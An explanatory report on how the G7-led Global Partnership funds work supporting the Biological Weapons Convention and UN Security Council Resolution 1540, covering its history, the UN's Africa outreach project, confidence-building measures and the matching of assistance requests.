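# How the Global Partnership supports the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540

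## The Partnership, the Convention and the resolution

The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction is a G7-led group of 30 countries and the European Union. Its members pay for projects meant to keep chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and from states that seek them. Some of these projects help governments carry out the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540. The BWC, in force since 1975, bans weapons made from microbes or from toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Neither text gives the Partnership a role, but its members voluntarily fund legal advice, training and equipment that many governments cannot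 afford.

### Origins

The leaders of the G8 (today's G7 plus Russia) founded the Partnership at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In their founding statement, they promised to stop terrorists "or those that harbour them" from getting weapons of mass destruction (G8, 2002). The United States would commit $10 billion over ten years and the other members another $10 billion. The United States had been paying to dismantle the Soviet arsenal since 1992, and Akbulut (2013), in *The G8 Global Partnership*, attributes the deal partly to pressure from Congress for other rich countries to share the cost.

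Most of the early money went to Russia. According to Akbulut, by the end of 2010 the Partnership had helped destroy 20,000 tons of Russian chemical weapons and dismantle 190 of 198 retired nuclear submarines. Far less was done on biology. Trevor Smith, a Canadian official who has worked on the Partnership since its founding, said in The Trench's *Response is failure in the primary mission of preventing CBW* (2024) that Russia did not want to focus on biological threats.

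In 2008 the G8 endorsed projects anywhere in the world. According to Smith, this was because the raw materials for weapons turned out to exist everywhere, especially pathogens, which anyone can collect from an outbreak. He illustrates this with the later Ebola epidemic of 2014–15. By his figures, the response left 300,000 samples behind in three West African countries, 80,000 of them in Sierra Leone. Smith is an official making the case for his own programme, but his point doesn't depend on these figures, because microbes multiply and one viable sample could be enough to start a weapons programme.

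At their 2010 summit in Muskoka, Canada, G8 leaders asked their experts what the Partnership should do after its first ten years. The Global Partnership Working Group prepared an assessment for the 2011 summit in Deauville, France, which led to four priorities: nuclear and radiological security, biological security, the engagement of scientists with weapons-relevant knowledge, and the implementation of Resolution 1540. Smith told The Trench that Russia accepted the biological priority on the understanding that the work would happen outside Russia. Russia left the Partnership when the other members expelled it from the G8 in 2014.

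The Deauville text on Resolution 1540 was modest. As quoted in the British Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013), it provided that members "could" offer equipment, expertise and training to countries that lacked the means to comply and asked for help. Akbulut found it hard to think of any work on dangerous materials that would not fit under the resolution, which is a reason to be careful with any later count of "1540 projects".

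### How it works and who pays

*Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction* (2023), a working paper by Japan, Canada and Germany for BWC members, lists the Partnership's 31 members. Most are European or belong to the G7. The others include Chile, Mexico, Jordan, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. No African state is on the list, although the Partnership's main biological initiative is in Africa.

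The chair of the Global Partnership rotates with the G7 presidency, so Canada led in 2025 and France leads in 2026. According to its *How We Work*, members and the organizations that carry out projects meet twice a year in plenary to review progress and discuss where to act next. Four expert sub-working groups meet under the plenary. They cover nuclear and radiological security, biological security, chemical security, and problems that cut across all of these areas. The chair country appoints the heads of these groups every year.

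The Partnership's members coordinate but "operate independently", Smith told The Trench, and it is not "a single pot of money". In 2002 the members promised a joint total, but they dropped this at Deauville. The Arms Control Association's *G-8 Extends WMD Initiative* quotes the new formula, under which participants decide on funding "on a national, joint, or multilateral basis". A government can run its own programme abroad, give money to an international organization, or add a small amount to a project that another member manages. The Czech Republic did the last of these when it put about $150,000 towards equipment for a Russian plant that destroyed chemical weapons.

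"Funded by the Partnership" means that one or more members paid for a project from their own budgets and that it counts as part of their contribution. The project might have gone ahead without the Partnership. The Kananaskis rules let governments count expansions of programmes they already had, and Akbulut doubts that the United States had to raise its spending much, if at all, to meet its pledge. The Partnership itself adds information and introductions. Members learn who is paying for what and where the gaps are, and Davenport (2026), in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*, describes a matchmaking process that pairs donors with projects.

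### What the members have agreed to aim for

The Global Partnership's members revised their founding principles in 2025, under Canada's presidency. The first of the *Principles & Guidelines* commits them to promote the "adoption, universalization, effective implementation and, where necessary, strengthening" of treaties and other instruments against weapons of mass destruction, and to strengthen the institutions that implement them. Universalization means bringing every state into a treaty. This wording is broad enough to cover the BWC, Resolution 1540 and the UN offices that serve both.

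For biology there is a more specific list, the "deliverables". The Global Partnership's *Biological Security* sets out five:

- secure and account for dangerous biological materials
- anticipate, prevent, detect, investigate and disrupt their deliberate misuse
- identify, attribute and respond to biological attacks quickly
- "reinforce and strengthen the BTWC" (another abbreviation for the BWC) and related obligations, principles and practices
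- promote safe and responsible conduct in the biological sciences

The Partnership dates the first version of the list to 2010, while the Foreign & Commonwealth Office dates it to 2012. The British report also shows that the fourth aim originally referred only to non-proliferation "principles, practices and instruments", without naming the Convention. By 2023, when Japan, Canada and Germany reproduced the list, it included the Convention. The change was probably made in a 2018 review, the only one the Partnership mentions between those versions.

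The November 2025 revision kept the five aims but changed their wording. The second aim now includes "anticipate" and "investigate", and the third includes "attribute", meaning to establish who was behind an attack. The fourth now covers "counter-terrorism" obligations as well as disarmament and non-proliferation ones. The added term fits Resolution 1540 well, though the aim does not name the resolution. Because none of the five aims includes a number or a date, they are much more useful for sorting projects than for judging whether the projects worked.

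### What the Convention requires

Article I of the BWC forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. Legality depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but the same culture would be illegal without a protective or other peaceful purpose. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts 190 members, including Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025.

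Article IV requires each member to take whatever measures are necessary, under its own constitution, to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. For most countries, that means passing at least a criminal law, so joining the treaty is not enough by itself.

In return for giving up biological weapons, members of the Convention have a right under Article X to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, which they also undertake to facilitate. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security point out that each state decides for itself how much exchange this duty requires. Partnership members present their own biological projects as Article X cooperation, so a donor can describe a new laboratory lock both as threat reduction and as help that the treaty promises.

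The BWC has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organization in The Hague that visits factories and checks declarations, but talks on a comparable system for biology collapsed in 2001. The lack of inspections is a handicap because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment and look alike from outside. Members rely instead on confidence-building measures (CBMs), annual reports that they agreed on in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", in the words of UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention*. The reports cover a government's high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine plants and any past weapons programme. Feakes (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, calls them the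 treaty's only formal tool for transparency.

A CBM helps indirectly. If a country has declared a new laboratory and explained its purpose, its neighbours have less reason to suspect the building. If it has declared nothing, they can at least ask why. But nobody checks the reports. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, lists low participation, doubts about accuracy and completeness, too little analysis, and restricted access to many submissions. A country's first CBM is therefore decent evidence that its ministries have learned to gather the information, but weak evidence about what happens in its laboratories.

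BWC members have been trying to agree on stronger measures. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that their working group ended its December 2025 session without a final report. The group is expected to finalize its recommendations at a session on 7–11 December 2026, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

### What the resolution requires

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 because it wanted rules about terrorists and traffickers that would apply everywhere, whereas the BWC binds only governments that choose to join it. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the BWC.

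Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, or from attempting, assisting or financing them. Paragraph 3 takes the most work, because it requires trained customs officers, licensing staff and a budget every year, while a parliament can satisfy much of paragraph 2 with a single vote. Under paragraph 3, states must account for dangerous materials and secure them, protect the places that hold them, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports and transshipment (the passage of goods through a port on the way to another destination).

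The two instruments overlap a good deal in practice. Suppose a country passes one law on dangerous pathogens:

| Part of the law | Duty under the BWC | Duty under Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Prison for anyone who makes or keeps a pathogen as a weapon | Article IV: prohibit | Paragraph 2: prohibiting laws |
| Licences, inventories and locked storage for laboratories that hold listed pathogens | Article IV: prevent | Paragraph 3: accounting and physical protection |
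| Permits for sending listed pathogens abroad | Article III: no transfers for weapons | Paragraph 3: export controls |

The government can then report the same law in both its CBM and its report on Resolution 1540. A donor that pays for one drafting workshop can likewise fairly claim to have supported both instruments. But their requirements only partly overlap. A law that punished private groups but exempted the army would satisfy paragraph 2 of the resolution but not the BWC, which allows no such exception. And a government with a flawless pathogen law could still have to meet the resolution's requirements on nuclear and chemical materials, which the BWC does not cover.

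### Who does what at the United Nations

The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) is the BWC's small secretariat in Geneva. It prepares meetings and background papers, collects and circulates the CBMs, and advises governments that want to join the treaty or carry it out. It cannot inspect a laboratory or rule that a member has broken the treaty. Partnership members add to its resources. Japan, Canada and Germany mention support for the ISU's project in Africa and for a fund that helps poorer countries take part in BWC meetings.

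The ISU is part of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a department of the UN Secretariat with a much wider remit. For Resolution 1540, UNODA helps governments write voluntary action plans, trains officials and keeps regional coordinators in Africa and Asia, but it has no authority over the states it helps.

The 1540 Committee has a political mandate because it is a body of the Security Council. With help from a Group of Experts, it reports to the Council on how states are implementing the resolution, and it passes requests for assistance on to possible donors. The Council has extended its mandate to 30 November 2032. The Committee cannot impose penalties, which only the Council could do, and it has no fund to meet the requests it receives. UNODA runs a trust fund that can pay for work on the resolution. UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* lists the fund's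 contributors, and most of them, including Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, are also members of the Partnership.

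## Helping African states join and carry out the Convention

The ISU has four staff posts for a treaty with 189 members. Since 2022, Partnership money has let it do much more in Africa than four people could, through a project called "Supporting Universalization and Effective Implementation of the BWC in Africa". In that time, the UN has held more than 50 events across the continent, and two African countries have joined the treaty. It is hard to say how much of this the project caused, because the European Union and France were paying for similar work.

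### Where the project came from and who pays

According to UNODA's *Supporting Universalization and Effective Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention in Africa*, several African members had said they needed help with the BWC, and demand was growing. In 2020 the Partnership launched its Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA). The ISU saw a chance to get the governments' requests funded, so it turned them into a project and approached the donors.

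SIMBA covers much more than the treaty. The Global Partnership's *GP Statement to the Preparatory Committee* (2022) lists SIMBA's four pillars as biosafety and biosecurity, national frameworks, disease surveillance, and non-proliferation. Members have also backed a surveillance partnership with the World Health Organization and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). That surveillance partnership expanded to seven countries in May 2025, according to the Global Partnership's *Signature Initiative Latest News*. The BWC project is more modest and deals mostly with paperwork.

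Since no African state belongs to the Partnership, there is a risk that donors will set the priorities. Wilton Park's *Operationalizing Africa Signature Initiative* (2022), the report of a meeting on SIMBA, says that "the GP is here to support but Africa will have to drive". The BWC project partly follows this principle, because the ISU helps members when they ask. But governments with little interest in the treaty are the least likely to ask.

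The Partnership members that have paid for the project are Canada, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy probably joined later, since UNODA did not include it when it thanked the donors in December 2023. UNODA does not say how much each gave. The clearest figure is for a Canadian grant to UNODA of 4.5 million Canadian dollars, publicly recorded in Global Affairs Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa*. The grant runs from 2 March 2026 to 31 March 2029, so the work will continue for about three years after the original project was due to end.

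But the grant also covers Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and the record does not divide the money by region, so the whole sum should not be counted as spending on Africa. Only the outreach to non-members is confined to Africa, which makes sense because every Asia-Pacific state has now joined (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025).

### Four aims

The project has four aims. For each, the UN can do preparatory work, but the government has to take the decisive step. UNODA's *Supporting the Universalization and Effective Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), a presentation to BWC members, is the main source for the services listed in the middle column.

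| Aim | What the ISU and UNODA do | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accession | Brief ministers and members of parliament, and arrange visits | Approve the treaty at home, then deposit a formal document in London, Moscow or Washington |
| Legislation | Compare existing laws with the treaty and help to draft new ones | Get ministries to agree on a bill, then pass and enforce it |
| CBMs | Train officials to fill in the forms and to find the information | Collect the information and file a report by 15 April every year |
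| National contact points | Train the people appointed | Name an official or office and tell the ISU |

By May 2025 the UN had organized 39 workshops in Africa and trained more than 1,200 people, according to UNODA (2025). Nakamitsu (2025), in *Opening Remarks African Conference on the Biological Weapons Convention*, reported a total of more than 50 activities by that November. Five of the workshops each covered a whole region of the continent. At least 18 countries have also had their own event or shared one with one or two neighbours.

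### Accession: the case of Comoros

Comoros, a small island state in the Indian Ocean, is the best-documented case. Three sources describe its path: NACOSTI's *Regional Workshop on Implementation of the BWC in Eastern Africa*, from the Kenyan science commission that co-hosted the first workshop; the United Nations' *Report on universalization activities* (2024); and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

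- **18–19 October 2022:** Comorian delegates attend the project's East African workshop in Mombasa, Kenya.
- **March 2023:** Comoros takes part in a high-level parliamentary visit.
- **13–15 June 2023:** Its representatives attend the North African workshop.
- **19 July 2024:** The National Assembly approves a decree that authorizes the president to join the treaty.
- **14 February 2025:** Comoros deposits its document of accession and becomes the 188th member.
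- **July 2025:** It holds a national workshop on carrying out the treaty, which includes training on CBMs.
- **12 September 2025:** By this date it has named a contact point but has not filed a CBM.

Comoros joined the Convention 28 months after the first workshop. Almost seven of those months came after the National Assembly had approved the decree, when the government only had to deliver a document. The ISU and UNODA kept in contact with Comoros about this last step. Such reminders take little effort and could matter a lot in a small foreign ministry where nobody opposes the treaty but other work takes priority.

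The sequence of events makes it plausible that the project contributed to Comoros's accession, but it was not the only effort to encourage membership. EEAS's *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, credits an EU-funded project with supporting the accession. The United States told the ISU that it had itself approached the Comorian government in 2024. VERTIC's *NIM Associate Legal Officer speaks at regional BWC universalisation workshop* (2021) records that the EU had backed a workshop for African non-members in 2021, before the Partnership's project existed.

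As a rough comparison, four of the twelve countries at the Mombasa workshop had not joined the BWC: Comoros, Djibouti, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan joined in 2023 and Comoros in 2025, while Djibouti and Somalia still have not. Chad received much the same support as Comoros but had not joined by November 2025. It sent a delegation to the Central African workshop, its foreign ministry officials visited Geneva in December 2023, and UNODA held an event in its capital in February 2024.

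Three Pacific states joined without help from the Africa project. Tuvalu and Micronesia acceded in mid-2024 and Kiribati in May 2025, after outreach that the EU and Australia supported. All this suggests that persistent contact, whoever pays for it, can bring in small states with no strong objection to the treaty, though these states might have joined anyway.

Total BWC membership grew from 184 at the time of the Mombasa workshop, according to NACOSTI's *Eastern African States to Convene Workshop in Kenya for Strengthening Regional Approaches* (2023), to 189 in November 2025. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, but it names no new member that is missing from the UN's count, and the UN lists Kiribati as the 189th.

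Eight states remain outside the Convention. Five are African (Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea and Somalia), and the others are Haiti, Israel and Syria. In November 2024 the United Nations reported that Chad had started the process of joining, and that Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti and Somalia were waiting for information or help, or had other priorities. It expected no action soon from Egypt, Israel or Syria. The project therefore has perhaps four realistic candidates left in Africa, so even complete success would add few members.

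### Legislation

The project has produced fewer results on legislation. Since 2022 UNODA has, for the first time, had its own team of lawyers for African states. They review a country's laws, point out what is missing and run drafting workshops. In Cameroon, which joined the BWC in 2013, they presented their assessment in April 2025 and discussed with officials which laws to amend.

After that, the pace depends on the government. According to UNODA's *Experts discuss ODA's pivotal role in supporting African states* (2024), Botswana ratified the treaty in 1992 but did not adopt its law against biological weapons until June 2018. Only "a handful" of African members had such laws by December 2023. In its May 2024 presentation, UNODA reported that many drafts were awaiting government review, that few countries in the region had comprehensive laws for others to copy, and that ministries often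 disagreed because a pathogen law affects the police, customs, the army, hospitals and industry.

Passing biosecurity legislation can be slow even when a government is willing, as in Kenya. Kenya hosted the Mombasa workshop, had a legal workshop under the project by May 2024 and reports every year through confidence-building measures (CBMs). In November 2025, a senior Kenyan official told delegates from 49 African countries that his government was still "finalising" its biosecurity bill, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya rallies African nations to tighten biosecurity laws*.

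Four years is a short time in which to judge a project's effect on legislation. A workshop in 2024 might contribute a great deal to a law that passes in 2029, and counting the laws passed so far would miss it. Counting laws could also overstate the project's effect. If Kenya passes its bill soon, the project will be only one of many influences on it.

### Contact points

Naming a contact point is the easiest of the four steps, since it can take a single letter. BWC members agreed in 2006 that each should have one to coordinate domestic work, prepare the CBMs and answer other members' questions. By December 2023, 38 of the 48 African members had done so. The *Declaration by the representatives of African States Parties* (2025), adopted at a UNODA conference in Nairobi that November, noted a "considerable increase" in appointments.

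Credit is shared here too, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/494* (2025) attributes a rise in appointments of contact points to six regional training courses that the EU had funded, one of them for Africa. However, UNODA lists staff turnover among the main obstacles in Africa, so a country can officially have a contact point even though the person who attended the training has moved to another job.

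### CBMs

Preparing a CBM takes much more work. The 30 officials at the Cameroon workshop spent the second day working out who in the country had the information for each form and how to collect it. The contact point from Mauritania, which files CBMs regularly, had explained how his country does it.

In December 2023, UNODA reported that 14 African states had filed at least one CBM, but a single count cannot show a trend. Worldwide, the number of BWC members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. One country filed for the first time in 2020, and nine did in the first eight months of 2025. Daniel Feakes, who heads the ISU, presented the worldwide figures to members in August 2025, and they appear in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Members filed a record 113 reports in 2024, and by 12 September 2025 they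 had filed 108 for the next round.

A good number of African states probably filed their first reports between the end of 2023 and August 2025. If UNODA's count is right, 34 of the 48 African members had never filed at the end of 2023, but by August 2025 only 35 members worldwide had never filed. It seems much less likely that nearly all of those 35 were African, and the Nairobi declaration commends African members that "recently submitted" their first reports.

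This still doesn't show that the project was responsible. The share of members submitting annual CBMs first passed half in 2021, a year before the Mombasa workshop. The EU credits its own courses with contributing to the rise since then, and the ISU opened a simpler electronic filing system in March 2024. The ISU has run 55 CBM training events since 2022, but these reached 145 members around the world, so they don't measure the Africa project. A better test would compare later CBM filings from African countries that had a national CBM workshop with those from similar African countries that did not.

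### Why participation stays low, and whether training helps

In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, the Johns Hopkins study, many of the 53 interviewees said that the first report is by far the hardest. Officials have to learn what information the forms require and find the right people in several ministries, universities and companies, and training would have to help them do this. In later years they can update the previous report.

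Training suits this problem well. It can also make a first report easier, because the rules allow incomplete ones. Some interviewees favoured Japan's proposal that a country start with a single form and add others over time. The sharp rise in first-time reports is what one would expect if a lack of know-how had been holding countries back.

Other causes are harder to address with a workshop. The interviewees disagreed about whether members have to file, since the treaty doesn't mention CBMs. Some complained of reporting fatigue, because the same few officials often have to write reports for Resolution 1540 and the World Health Organization as well. Many members also doubt that the reports are worth the effort, and it is difficult to persuade an overworked official to spend two weeks on a document that few of its intended readers read. Feakes reports that when the ISU polled about 60 contact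 points at a workshop in Geneva in late 2024, 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' CBMs, and only 7% did so regularly.

Feakes also reported that many contact points have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. A law or a cabinet decision could give them that power, but training can't, so the slow legislative work may matter for CBMs too. Of those polled, 42% had worked on CBMs for only one or two years, and this turnover means the training has to be repeated regularly.

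Both sets of answers come from people who were already fairly engaged. Of the 23 interviews with delegations in the Johns Hopkins study, 17 were with countries that reported regularly and only two with countries that had rarely or never reported. The ISU polled officials whose governments had sent them to Geneva. Countries that have never reported may have simpler reasons, such as a war or too few staff in the foreign ministry.

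On this evidence, training is a good way to get a country to file its first report, but we have less reason to expect it to keep the country reporting for ten years. If most of the nine countries that filed for the first time in 2025 stop after a year or two, a lack of know-how was not the main problem.

### Other support through the ISU

Partnership members also contribute to the BWC's sponsorship programme, which helps pay for delegates from poorer countries to attend meetings. The programme relies on voluntary contributions, and the Nairobi declaration calls for more. Without it, some of the countries that the treaty's assistance is meant for would be absent when members discuss that assistance.

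Some of the support concerns Article VII, which requires members to help a state that a violation of the treaty has exposed to danger. The duty applies once the Security Council has decided that the danger exists, and that decision could be slow or vetoed. The article also does not specify who would send what. The Global Partnership's *Feature Materials* describes support from 2020 for an ISU effort to develop an international framework for managing such an emergency. In Nairobi, African members backed giving a victim emergency aid while the Council is still deliberating.

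The EU runs the largest parallel programme. It has given over 14 million euros since 2006, according to UNODA, mostly for training and similar help in developing countries. Two of its Council Decisions are now in operation. The 2024 decision funds work to expand the treaty's membership in the Pacific, help with national implementation and contributions to the sponsorship programme. The 2025 decision provides about 1.47 million euros, mainly for an annual course for new contact points, a global meeting of contact points and preparations for the treaty's 2027 Review Conference.

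Because UNODA carries out both the EU's projects and the Partnership's, it can divide the work between them. Most clearly, EU money funds outreach to non-members in the Pacific, while Partnership money funds outreach in Africa. The 2025 decision also rules out duplicating the 2024 one. In other cases, donors deliberately fund the same work. UNREC's *National workshop on strengthening the implementation of the BWC* records that France and the Partnership jointly paid for a CBM workshop in Togo in October 2023. The EU is itself a member of the Partnership, so the division between the two programmes is partly an accounting distinction.

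African officials may find the arrangement less clear than the donors do. UNODA's 2024 list of obstacles includes "confusion regarding available assistance", and the Nairobi declaration calls for stronger coordination among those who provide it.

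## Matching requests for help under Resolution 1540

A government that needs help meeting its duties under Resolution 1540 can ask the 1540 Committee. The Committee has no money for projects, so it passes the request to governments and organizations that might pay for one or carry it out. Diplomats call this assistance matching, and it has worked poorly for most of the resolution's history. By 2016, 59 states had asked for help, and few of the replies addressed their specific requests. Partnership members have tried to improve the process, first by bringing donors and recipients together at their own meetings and later through a Canadian-funded public database of projects. Most of the help that governments receive probably does not go through the Committee.

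### From request to project

A guide by UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, explains how to apply. The full route has five steps:

1. The government reports to the Committee on its laws and controls. It can also write a voluntary action plan that sets out what it still has to do.
2. It fills in a request form, naming the part of the resolution concerned, the help it wants and any related help it has already had. It can send the form through its UN mission in New York, or put the request in its report or action plan.
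3. The Committee publishes the request and sends it to possible providers.
4. A provider makes an offer.
5. The two sides agree on a project.

The Committee can help states write reports, action plans and requests for assistance, but it has to find donors to help with new laws, detection equipment or customs training. In 2010 it adopted a procedure for sending requests to suitable donors within a week, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012).

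UNODA helps mainly at the first step. It has supported 23 action plans since 2011, according to *1540er* (2025), its newsletter on the resolution. For comparison, the 1540 Committee had received 48 plans from 39 states by November 2025, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Partnership members take part at the fourth step, as donors. They are not obliged to answer a request, and the Partnership cannot accept one as a group because it has no common fund.

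Madagascar's *Demande d’assistance adressée au Comité 1540* (2024), a typical recent request, asks for an assessment of the country's legal framework and names the minister of the armed forces as the first contact. This request is fairly easy to meet because a donor can estimate the cost and a few lawyers can do the work.

### Why states have to ask

The Committee waits for governments to request help, which suits a resolution that had a contentious start. In 2004 the 15-member Security Council told every country what its laws must prohibit. Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists but warned against letting the Council "define the legislative requirements for member states". One leading member of the movement said it would "not accept externally prescribed norms or standards" that conflicted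 with its constitution or national interests.

Román Oyarzun Marchesi, the Spanish ambassador who chaired the Committee in 2015 and 2016, recalls this dispute in *The 1540 Compass* (Center for International Trade & Security, 2016). He writes that the same country had changed its position by 2016, joining calls for "full and effective implementation" and describing the resolution as one of the most important instruments of its kind. At a meeting that June, 58 states spoke in support, and he saw "little if any divide" left.

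Oyarzun Marchesi was describing his own committee's work, and governments can easily make supportive speeches in New York. Still, 176 states had reported on their implementation by then, and 185 of 193 had done so by November 2025. Nobody seems to have refuted the original objection, which was about who may make law. Governments apparently tolerate the result, probably in part because they choose what assistance to request.

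### The British presidency of 2013

Resolution 1540 repeats the Partnership's 2002 principles, "often word for word", according to *1540 Assistance Support Initiative*, a 2021 article by Cupitt, a researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington. The Partnership made the resolution a priority in 2011, and Britain acted on this during its presidency in 2013.

Daniel Shepherd, the Foreign Office official who coordinated Britain's presidency, describes the year in the Center for International Trade & Security's *The 1540 Compass* (2014). He chaired two of the Partnership's three meetings and had earlier been a vice-chair of the 1540 Committee, so he knew the matching problem from both sides. Britain's four themes were better implementation of the resolution, more effective projects, responsible science and a wider membership.

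At the February meeting, the coordinator of the Committee's Group of Experts briefed the delegates on its work. At the June meeting, funders, recipients and the organizations that carry out projects spent half a day working out where new projects would do most good. They were in effect trying to do in person the matching that the Committee does by correspondence. The British hosts gave priority to requests under Resolution 1540 and publicized the Committee's compendium of requests and offers.

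Britain also used the June meeting to reach governments outside the Partnership. Many states that lack the staff to implement the resolution have an embassy in London, so the hosts invited their diplomats to a separate session. The coordinator and other specialists encouraged them to report to the Committee and explained how their countries could meet their obligations. This was a cheap way to reach many countries at once, though the diplomats could only pass the advice on to their governments.

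The October meeting dealt with dual-use research, meaning science that could be used for both peaceful purposes and weapons. Members of the Group of Experts attended again. Shepherd linked this research to the resolution through "intangible transfers", in which someone passes on knowledge, for instance by email, without shipping goods. He suggested that the Partnership could support information security at universities and codes of conduct for scientists.

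In December, Britain sent the Committee a national action plan and an updated report on its own implementation of the resolution. Shepherd said it did so because it should "practice what it preaches".

Shepherd writes that the June session "helped match donors with recipient countries", but he does not name any donor and recipient that were matched or any project that followed. His overall judgement, that the presidency "raised the profile" of the resolution, is modest and believable. Some projects may well have come out of the meeting, because an introduction in June 2013 could have led to a contract two years later without anyone recording the connection. Shepherd also expected to continue the work with Russia, which was due to chair the Partnership in 2014, but the other members suspended Russia from the G8 that year.

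### How many requests donors have met

The best figures come from Oyarzun Marchesi's article, the 2025 briefing to the Security Council, and the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2024).

| Period | Requests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2016 | 59 states and two regional organizations | 45 positive replies, mainly from international organizations |
| November 2023 to November 2024 | Four new or updated | Two states gave feedback on the status of their requests |
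| January to November 2025 | Five new | No figure |

The 45 positive replies are only offers, and several can answer the same request, so they do not show how many requests donors met. Oyarzun Marchesi found "very few examples" of replies that addressed the specifics of a request, even where help did arrive. Neither of the later briefings gives the number of requests donors have met, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

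Requests are now rare compared with offers. UNICRI counted 29 requests in June 2024: 14 from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. By November 2025, 46 states and 20 organizations had told the 1540 Committee that they could help, but it had received only five new requests that year. *What's New?*, the Committee's log of changes to its website, shows that it published requests from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala, among others, in 2025. It seems unlikely that so few governments need help. Some have probably concluded that the procedure isn't worth the trouble, while others get help elsewhere.

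### Why matching is hard

A 2016 review of the resolution revealed what Cupitt calls "a broken process" for turning requests for help into projects. In his account, the review identified two problems that outsiders could work on. Governments had too little information about the help available, and their requests did not meet donors' requirements.

The second problem is that many requests are vague. According to the Stimson Center, the Committee has found that many governments cannot get beyond "high-level, generic statements of need". If a country asks for help with border security, for example, a donor cannot tell whether it needs a scanner, a list of controlled goods or a training course, so the donor cannot set a budget. But the country needs specialists to write a more precise request, and it may be asking for help because it lacks them.

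Donors make this worse because, as Oyarzun Marchesi observes, governments with their own aid programmes concentrate them in a limited number of countries. Other countries have fewer places to ask for help. The Stimson Center reports that there is also no single forum where states that need help can meet those that offer it, and that both sides are dissatisfied with the process. The British session in June 2013 was such a forum, but it lasted half a day.

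Oyarzun Marchesi proposed a dedicated fund, which would let international organizations develop projects without waiting for a donor, and regional conferences where states could compare their needs. Benjamin Fontes of the International Federation of Biosafety Associations, writing in the same issue, suggested pairing governments with experienced grant writers. This would cost much less than either of the other proposals and would directly address the vagueness of the requests.

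In 2017 the Stimson Center began its Assistance Support Initiative with Canadian money, and a year later it put a searchable database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear projects online. A typical entry shows who paid, who did the work, who received the help, what it involved and how long it lasted. The database grew from 986 programmes and projects in 2018 to more than 1,500 by 2021. A government can use it to find donors that have supported similar work elsewhere, and a donor can check whether someone has already done what it is planning. Stimson staff have also helped more than a dozen states individually to find possible partners.

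The Global Partnership now carries the database on its website, which makes sense because its lists of members' projects are among the main sources for the entries. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records a grant of 1,959,500 Canadian dollars for 2018 to 2021 that paid for the database and two other activities.

Cupitt acknowledges that a database built on voluntary reporting gives "only an imperfect snapshot". An old entry shows that a donor once paid for something, but the donor may not pay again. He gives no count of projects that began because someone used the database, so it is hard to say how much it has improved matching.

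The database held more than 1,500 programmes and projects in 2021, while the Committee had counted 45 positive replies in its first twelve years. These figures measure different things, since the database includes projects that nobody requested through the Committee. But the gap is so large that the Committee's procedure must account for only a small share of the help countries receive. Its poor record of matching requests is therefore weak evidence about assistance as a whole.

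### The gap in biology

Oyarzun Marchesi pointed out in 2016 that states had not implemented the resolution equally well for all three kinds of weapon, and he suspected that differences between international organizations were one reason. Governments can get help with nuclear materials from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has long-standing assistance programmes. They can turn to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for help with chemicals, though it has fewer resources. He wrote that "no comparable mechanism is available" for biology.

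This is still largely true, because the BWC has only a small secretariat. More help exists than in 2016, including the Partnership's project in Africa and a BWC database of assistance under Article X, whose designers drew on Stimson's experience. The Global Partnership says the World Health Organization published guidance on laboratory biosecurity in 2024 with American support. But much of this work depends on grants that expire, while a permanent agency can still answer a request next year. Partnership money therefore probably matters more in biology.

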